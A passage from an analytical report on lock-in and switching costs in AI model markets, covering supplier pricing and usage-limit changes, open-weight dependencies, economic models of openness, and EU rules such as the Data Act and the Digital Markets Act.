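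The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that newer training methods make this kind of increase hard to avoid. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his argument: reinforcement learning helps a model mainly by teaching it to make good use of longer outputs, so customers pay for the improvement every time they run the model. Epoch AI replies that the burden doesn't last, because the cost of reaching any particular level of ability falls quickly. Both can be right, because the newest abilities can cost more per task while last year's become cheap, whether or not customers are locked in.

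Customers can often avoid the higher cost without changing supplier. Martindale (2026) reports in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* that mid-range models offer about 90% of the best models' ability at a sixth of the cost.

Some price increases don't show up in list prices. For example, newer Claude models use more tokens for the same text, so customers pay more even if the price per token stays the same. New customers pay for the extra tokens too, so this isn't clear evidence that suppliers raise prices once customers depend on them.

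### Claude's changing limits

Anthropic raised the weekly limits for Claude Code by 50% on 13 May 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) described the increase as temporary and, after an extension, gave 19 August as its last day. Anthropic then extended the increase again to mid-September, when it planned to substitute a permanent 25% increase over the standard limit.

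If the standard limit was 100 units a week, subscribers had 150 over the summer and 125 afterwards. Reece (2026), a software developer, quoted Anthropic's calculation that this was a 17% reduction and called it "actually bad news". But people who had subscribed before May still had more than they originally paid for. Someone who joined in June and built a working routine around the higher limit lost something, though the published terms had warned that the higher limit would end.

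In October, Anthropic began removing the cap on how much subscribers to its $200 plan could use Claude in any five-hour period. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026), most current subscribers were included from the start, while newer accounts could still be capped. This favoured existing customers, whereas a company exploiting lock-in would be more likely to give newcomers the better deal.

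In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting customers use their Claude subscriptions to run OpenClaw, an AI agent made outside the company, as it had already done with OpenCode. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" (Tangermann, 2026, *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*). Both restrictions also favoured Anthropic's own tools.

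A supplier can demand more of its users' attention by adding advertisements to a free service. In 2026, OpenAI tested advertisements in ChatGPT's free version and its cheapest paid plan. Someone with years of saved conversations may tolerate more advertisements before leaving than a new user would. But advertisements also help fund the computing for free users, and new users see them too. It would be easier to identify whether OpenAI was taking advantage of users' dependence if it showed more advertisements to people with longer histories than to others who used ChatGPT as much.

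### GitHub Copilot moves to usage billing

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, sells a coding assistant called GitHub Copilot. Copilot plans used to include a monthly allowance of "premium requests". In April, GitHub (2026) announced that it would charge for tokens instead from 1 June, because a quick question and an hours-long coding session could cost the user the same amount. It said it had been absorbing much of the rising cost.

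The monthly fees stayed the same. A $10 plan would include $10 of credits, and a $19 business plan would include $19, with tokens charged at each model's API price. If a long session used $4 of tokens, the $10 plan would cover two and a half such sessions a month. GitHub also stopped letting people who had used up their allowance continue with a cheaper model.

GitHub gave existing Copilot business customers extra credits for three months. When these ended, included usage fell from $30 to $19 per person on the Business plan and from $70 to $39 on Enterprise, according to DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026). Customers therefore got 37% to 44% less included usage for the same fee. This resembles introductory pricing, except that the discount went to customers GitHub already had.

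New customers often couldn't buy Copilot. Neowin's *It's official* (2026) reported in April that Microsoft had paused new sign-ups for several individual plans as usage surged. ChangeRadar's *GitHub Copilot* (2026) found them still paused in late August, though existing customers could upgrade. It also listed $70 of monthly credits for the $39 plan, compared with the $39 of credits announced in April. Businesses paying by card could sign up again from September, but GitHub required payment before new users got access.

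Rising costs and a shortage of computing power are a more likely explanation than an attempt to profit from lock-in. GitHub turned new customers away, while a seller that wanted to profit from lock-in would have good reason to keep recruiting them.

Annual subscribers are a more doubtful case. They kept the old system until their plans expired, but GitHub began counting each use of a model as more premium requests, so subscriptions they had already paid for bought less. This increase applied only to them. They could limit the harm by switching to a monthly plan and receiving credit for the unused part of the year. Finding out whether GitHub treated them worse than new customers would require comparing what each group paid for the same work after June.

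### Losing access to a model

A customer can lose a model without any change in price. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, soon restored it for paying users, then removed it again in February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Running an old model for so few people uses machines and staff that could serve others. But ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom had kept using ChatGPT because of GPT-4o.

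In June 2025, Anthropic gave the coding company Windsurf less than five days' notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf at the time. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partners.

Windsurf bought some capacity from other hosts, and its users could connect their own Anthropic accounts. The sale to OpenAI then fell through, another coding company, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July, and Claude became available in Windsurf again. The shortage may explain why Anthropic had to limit some customer's access, but Windsurf's expected new owner explains why Anthropic chose Windsurf. Windsurf had built its product around Claude and found that it couldn't count on the supply, even though no price increase was involved.

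Suppliers can also cut off customers because of where they are based or who owns them. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by businesses in countries it doesn't serve, such as China, even if the companies themselves were elsewhere. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore could therefore lose access to Claude without having misused it. Anthropic said such owners could be forced to share data or help intelligence services, and could use Claude to develop competing models.

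Security is also Anthropic's reason for limiting access to Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic released it in November 2026 alongside Claude Fable 5.2, which uses the same underlying model but has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anyone can buy Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's reason is credible because a model that helps defenders find weaknesses in software can help attackers find them too.

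A security company that Anthropic turns down may have to compete with one it accepts. Anthropic could reduce suspicion that it favours partners by publishing its criteria, giving reasons for refusals and letting applicants appeal. If it regularly refused companies that competed with its own products while accepting similar ones that didn't, security would be a less convincing explanation for the refusals.

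### How to recognise capture

The clearest sign would be existing customers paying more than new ones for the same service at the same time:

loyalty penalty = existing customer's price − new customer's price

In the example where newcomers pay 7 and existing customers pay 11, existing customers pay a penalty of 4, which equals the cost of switching. Public prices for AI tokens are the same for everyone, so such a penalty would have to appear in private contracts. A researcher or regulator could look for it by comparing renewals with new contracts signed in the same month for the same models and amount of use. The amounts have to match because large customers usually negotiate discounts. A large, long-standing customer could pay less than a small newcomer and still pay more than it would if it could easily leave.

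The penalty could also be worse service. A supplier might charge everyone $100 a month but give new customers higher limits or faster answers. Comparing what new and existing customers pay to complete the same work would reveal this better than comparing their monthly fees.

If a supplier treats old and new customers alike, researchers could use Viard's method and look for a date when switching suddenly becomes easier, such as when a law starts requiring assistants to export their users' full history. If prices then fell, and fell most for the customers who had found it hardest to leave, the supplier had probably been charging them more because they were locked in.

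Comparing a closed developer's prices with those of companies that host open models could help show whether a price rise comes from lock-in or from higher computing costs. The hosts pay for similar chips, but their customers can leave more easily. If the cost of serving a million tokens rose by $1 for everyone, and hosts raised their prices by $1 while a closed developer raised its price by $3, computing costs wouldn't explain the extra $2. The developer might have a better model, or its customers might not be able to leave easily.

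## Whether openness protects customers from dependence

Customers of a company that hosts an open-weight model can usually leave more easily than customers of a closed developer, because other hosts sell the same model. Supporters of open weights go further and argue that no seller can lock in a customer, because customers can keep a copy of the weights and any company with suitable machines can run them.

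Both premises are largely true. Nobody can recall a published file, and popular open models have many hosts, though a licence like Kimi K3's can limit who may host the model. But the premises show only that the model's seller can't lock the customer in. The customer also needs machines, software, staff who know the model and eventually a better model, and it may depend on somebody else for each.

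### What a customer still depends on

A company can move an open model to another cloud more easily than it can move the databases and access controls around it. In December 2026 the European Commission concluded in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* that proprietary technical features make it difficult for businesses to leave Microsoft Azure or Amazon Web Services, and that heavy investment in AI is reinforcing their dependence on these services.

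Amazon has about 28% of the world cloud market, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, as Kirkwood reports in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (2026). A failure at Microsoft in mid-November disrupted health services, schools and police forces. In an outage like that, open weights help only a company that already has machines and a copy of its data elsewhere.

Companies that run models themselves can also come to depend on a chip maker's software. The code that runs a model quickly on Nvidia's chips often uses Nvidia's CUDA software, and other makers' chips need different code. For a popular model, somebody has usually written that different code already. A company that has written its own code for Nvidia's chips would have to rewrite and retest it to switch to another maker's. Companies that buy tokens from a host leave this problem to the host.

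Fine-tuning can tie a company to one family of models. By August 2026 developers had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Qwen, according to a Hugging Face count cited in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites research in which adaptations made for one version of a model worked less well after an update. A company that has fine-tuned Qwen may therefore have to repeat much of the work for the next Qwen. If so, switching to another family would add only the work of learning how an unfamiliar model behaves and where it fails.

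A developer can also stop publishing its models' weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Companies that had built on Llama kept their copies, but they had to look elsewhere for a better open model. They could do so because several other developers were still publishing theirs.

If four developers publish good models and each has an independent 20% chance of stopping in any year, the chance that all four stop in the same year is about one in 600. But the leading open developers are all Chinese, so a change of policy in Beijing could stop them all at once. An American ban like the one Washington debated in July could have much the same effect on American customers.

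### Why a developer might want customers to learn its model

Xu and colleagues point out that keeping a model is a different benefit from being able to carry one's experience over to another model. In the November 2026 version of their paper, they use a two-period economic model to work out how a developer would respond to this difference.

In the first period, one developer sells its AI model to a customer, which adapts it and builds a product for the public. The developer sets a high or low fee for each unit of use. It also chooses how open to make the model. Openness covers documentation, tools and legal rights as well as access to the weights, and more of it makes the model cheaper to adapt. The customer decides how much to adapt the model, considering only its profit in that period. A better-adapted product gets more use.

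In the second period, a rival offers an equally capable model at the low fee. The customer compares what it would cost to adapt each one:

cost of staying = c × Q₂² / [(1 + k × Q₁) × (1 + η₂)]

cost of leaving = c × Q₂² / [(1 + η₁) × (1 + η₂)]

Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts of adaptation in the two periods, and c sets its general cost. The developer's openness in the first period is η₁. In the second period both developers open up fully, to the same level η₂, because neither faces a later rival. The first developer also matches the rival's low fee, because it would lose the customer at the high one. The strength of learning, k, measures how much the customer's experience with the first model reduces the cost of adapting it again.

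The customer's experience therefore makes staying cheaper. But the tools and documentation the developer published in the first period also help the customer adapt the rival's model. With everything else equal, the customer stays if

k × Q₁ ≥ η₁

The developer has three strategies worth considering. With Harvest, it charges the high fee, makes the model fully open to encourage use, and accepts that the customer will leave. With Defend, it charges the high fee but limits openness just enough to keep the customer from leaving. With Dominate, it charges the low fee so that the customer uses the model heavily and learns a lot about it, which lets the developer be more open without losing the customer.

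The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its numerical examples. The customer earns 5 from each unit of use, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, and openness has a maximum of 1.5.

| Strength of learning (k) | Strategy | Fee | Openness | Adaptation in the first period | Customer's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Leaves |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Stays |
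| 0.23 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.40 | 1.8 | Stays |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | Stays |

When learning is weak, the developer would have to restrict openness severely to keep the customer. At a learning strength of 0.15, keeping the customer would earn the developer 7.3 over the two periods, compared with 7.8 from letting the customer go. By 0.20, keeping the customer earns more, so the developer sharply reduces openness. As learning gets stronger, the customer has more reason to stay, and the developer can relax the restriction a little. By 0.26, extra use creates so much useful experience that the developer earns more by cutting its fee and opening up again.

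A developer can therefore make its model nearly as open as possible and still keep its customer through learning, as in the example with k at 0.26.

Alibaba, which publishes Qwen and also sells hosting for it, is the closest real example of what the paper describes. The results don't apply as well to a choice between Claude and a weaker open model, because Xu and colleagues assume both models are equally capable. They also assume the customer doesn't think ahead. A company that did think ahead might experiment with a second model early on, even if that was worse in the short term, to make leaving easier later.

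### When compulsory openness backfires

A government might respond by requiring full openness. In this economic model, the customer would then always leave in the second period, so the developer would have no reason to charge a low fee in the first and would choose Harvest.

A developer already using Harvest would change nothing. One using Defend would keep its high fee but open up fully, and total welfare (both developers' profits, the customer's profit and the benefit to the public) would rise. One using Dominate would raise its fee, so the customer would do less adaptation at first but would gain later from finding the rival's model easier to adapt. If the early loss is larger than the later gain, Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap".

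In the numerical example where k is 0.26, the rule raises openness only from 1.41 to 1.50 but raises the fee fivefold. Welfare falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by 8.4 in the second, so total welfare falls by about 3%, from 158.7 to 154.2.

That loss is small compared with the gain the same rule can produce elsewhere in the example. At k = 0.20, where the developer would choose Defend, full openness raises total welfare from 56 to 154. The trap appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the range the paper considers. The fivefold jump also occurs partly because the example allows only two fees. A real developer could raise its price by less, a case Xu and colleagues leave for later research.

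The trap can also disappear if some of the customer's experience carries over to the rival's model. The developer then has less reason to offer a low fee, because the customer is harder to keep. Compulsory openness also has a better result, because the customer loses less of its experience when it leaves.

In the example, very little learning has to carry over to a rival's model to end the trap. Xu and colleagues add a second learning coefficient for the rival's model and find that the trap survives only while this coefficient is below about 0.005, compared with roughly 0.26 for the original model. Companies probably carry over more than that. Tursio, for example, could test a rival's model with the questions it built for moves between OpenAI's models.

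In another version of the model, where the rival has to pay to enter the market, compulsory openness can raise welfare by bringing in a competitor that would otherwise have stayed out. The paper is therefore a weak argument against an openness rule, though it does give good reason to watch prices after one is introduced.

A subsidy can go wrong in a similar way. If a government pays part of the customer's fee, a developer that would have chosen Dominate may switch to Defend. It then becomes less open and raises the fee by more than the subsidy, so the customer pays more than it did without the subsidy.

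### How a legal definition changes what developers publish

Governments are more likely to reward openness than to require it. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study a rule under which a regulator decides how open a model must be to count as open source, and developers that fall short pay a penalty. This could be the cost of paperwork from which open models are exempt. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties, but Qiu and colleagues note that a developer loses the exemption if it charges for the model.

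In their economic model, a developer and a specialist company first bargain over how to share revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make its model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the specialist pays to improve it. By opening up, the developer gives up licence fees and takes on the cost of preparing the release. In return it gains reputation and saves on hosting, because users run the model themselves. It meets the legal definition if

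penalty > required openness × (lost licence fees + release costs − gain in reputation − hosting costs saved)

Suppose full openness would cost a developer $60 million in licence fees and $20 million in release costs, but bring $10 million in reputation and save $10 million in hosting, for a net cost of $60 million. If the regulator's definition of openness requires half of full openness, complying costs $30 million, so a $40 million penalty is enough to persuade the developer to comply. If the regulator then requires full openness without raising the penalty, the developer does better to close the model completely and pay the $40 million.

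A stricter definition can therefore lead to less openness. None of the sixteen notable releases that Mozilla examined met the Open Source Initiative's definition, which fits the prediction for a strict definition with little or no penalty for failing to meet it. If the definition is very strict and the penalty is very high, the developer may withdraw the model.

The effects also depend on how good the model is. With a weak model, a well-chosen rule can benefit both companies, because the specialist improves the model enough to increase the revenue they share. With a strong model, the developer has more licence fees to lose, so the rule helps the specialist at the developer's expense. Qiu and colleagues conclude that regulators may have to adjust their rules as models improve.

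Qiu and colleagues' results concern how much developers publish, because they don't include a later rival. Xu and colleagues consider whether customers can leave after a developer has published. A rule could improve either one without improving the other. For example, a developer might publish its weights and a full account of its training data without making a rival's model any easier to adapt. If the aim is to reduce dependence, the definition should also give credit for tests and tools that work with other models.

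### The EU Data Act and the cost of leaving

Some laws, such as the EU's Data Act, try to make switching easier whether or not a product is open. The Act covers "data processing services", mainly cloud computing. Its text, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, requires providers to remove commercial, technical and contractual obstacles that stop customers from moving to another provider of the same type of service, moving to their own machines, or using several providers at once.

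Cloud providers in the EU may currently charge departing customers for costs directly linked to the move. From 12 January 2027, they may no longer charge for the move, including the transfer of the customer's data. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*, notes that customers can still face ordinary service fees, charges for moving data between two providers they use at the same time, and their own migration costs.

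Some cloud companies had already reduced these charges. TechRound reports that Google dropped its fees for using its cloud in parallel with another, while Microsoft charged for transfers at cost. Amazon said most of its customers paid nothing for transfers, because it gives everyone 100 gigabytes free each month.

The ban will save most AI customers little. If a cloud charges 9 cents a gigabyte to move data out, moving a billion tokens of saved conversations, or about 4 gigabytes, would cost 36 cents. At that rate, moving Kimi K3's weights would cost about $140. A company moving 50 terabytes of documents and databases would save $4,500, which is useful but much less than the $50,000 or $200,000 it might cost to test and rebuild an application.

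Spending commitments can matter more. Providers appear able to charge a proportionate penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, and a proposed amendment would make this explicit. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* adds that lawyers still don't know whether a customer has the right to end such a contract early or can only demand its data.

The amendment would also exempt some smaller providers and heavily adapted services from most of the switching rules for contracts signed by 12 September 2025. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it was not yet law when EU governments agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026.

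### Whether the Data Act covers AI models

A company that rents machines from a cloud to run an open model is buying cloud computing, so the Data Act's switching rules should protect it. It is less certain that the rules protect a company that sends requests to Claude or GPT through an API.

Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues on Oxford University's law blog that a model sold through a metered API is legally similar to a cloud service. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator, takes a broad view of cloud services in *data processing service*. It counts software that customers use over the internet, but not services such as music streaming, where the customer uses only a function that data processing makes possible. An API that businesses build into their own software looks more like online software than music streaming, but someone could argue that the customer is only buying answers.

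Latham & Watkins' *EU Data Act* treats the Act's coverage of AI as an open question. Greenberg Traurig says much the same about many kinds of online software, and expects that providers will have to judge for themselves whether they are covered until courts or official guidance settle the matter. As of December 2026, a company leaving Claude's API can make a reasonable claim under the Data Act but can't be sure of winning.

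Even if a company won a case under the switching rules, it would still have to do much of the work of changing providers. The provider would have to help it retrieve its data, but the company couldn't take Claude's behaviour with it. A company that runs an open model can take the model along with its data. Open weights and switching rules therefore work better together than either does alone.

### Clouds and chatbots under the Digital Markets Act

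The Digital Markets Act (DMA) places extra duties on very large platforms that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". On 8 December 2026 the Commission designated AWS and Azure, the first cloud services on its list. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply, and a company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

Kirkwood identifies two duties that could help cloud customers. A gatekeeper must let users switch between software and services they reach through its platform, which might stop a cloud provider from bundling its own software with its machines. The gatekeeper must also let users move their data continuously and in real time. A company could then keep an up-to-date copy of its data with a second provider, which would have been useful during Microsoft's outage. But lawmakers wrote few of the other duties with clouds in mind, and the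 Commission is still investigating whether the DMA suits cloud services.

The European Commission had designated 23 services under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) by April 2026, none of them an AI assistant, according to its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics points out that a chatbot, however large, can be designated only if it fits one of the DMA's existing categories, such as search engines or virtual assistants. The Commission plans to consider whether some AI services count as virtual assistants.

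For now, ChatGPT users can't use the EU's Digital Markets Act to demand a continuous transfer of their history and memory to Claude. EU data protection law gives them a right to a copy of the personal data they have provided, but the copy may leave out what the assistant inferred about them, and the new assistant may not be able to use it.

In January 2026 the Commission also opened proceedings under the DMA to specify how Google must let other companies' AI services work with Android and give rivals access to search data. These measures would help competing assistants reach users, but they wouldn't help users move their chat histories.

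Competition authorities can act where the DMA doesn't apply. The European Commission did so when it ordered Meta to let rival chatbots back into WhatsApp, nearly eight months after Meta changed its terms. Other authorities have mostly studied AI markets so far. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which identified technical switching costs and poor compatibility as reasons customers might stay with one supplier. They also cite a 2025 US Federal Trade Commission study of partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI. The study found that terms on ownership, revenue sharing, control and exclusivity varied, so a regulator would need to examine each contract to see whether it restricts customers.

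### What would show that switching rules work

The European Commission says the DMA has made digital markets fairer, and reports that more than 40 companies have built the DMA's data-transfer tools into their products. This shows that businesses find the tools useful, but it doesn't show how many people used them to leave a gatekeeper. The Commission was also judging its own work after only two years, and it found that many users and small businesses didn't know about their new rights.

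The January 2027 ban on switching charges offers a cleaner test. Researchers could compare a cloud's European customers with similar customers elsewhere, before and after the ban. If the share of European customers moving work to another provider each month rose from 1% to 2% while the share elsewhere stayed at 1%, the ban would be a likely cause. The comparison would fail if cloud companies dropped the charges worldwide. It could also show little change because several companies had already cut their charges.

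A law that makes leaving easier can also help customers who stay, because a cloud provider may offer them better terms to keep them. Researchers should therefore compare renewal prices as well as the number of customers who leave. If renewal prices fell in Europe without a similar fall elsewhere, that would be good evidence that the law had given customers more bargaining power.

For AI models, Xu and colleagues suggest measuring directly how much experience with one model carries over to another. A company could take teams with different amounts of experience with one model and give them the same new tasks, some on that model and some on a rival model, to the same standard of quality. If experience cuts the cost of the work by 40% on the familiar model and by 30% on the rival, most of what the teams have learned is useful elsewhere. If it cuts the cost on the rival by only 5%, the company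 depends heavily on the first model, even if it has the weights on its own machines.

Repeating the test after a new rule took effect would show whether customers could reuse more of their experience. Regulators would also need to record what developers charge and publish, because developers might respond to easier switching by raising fees or sharing less.
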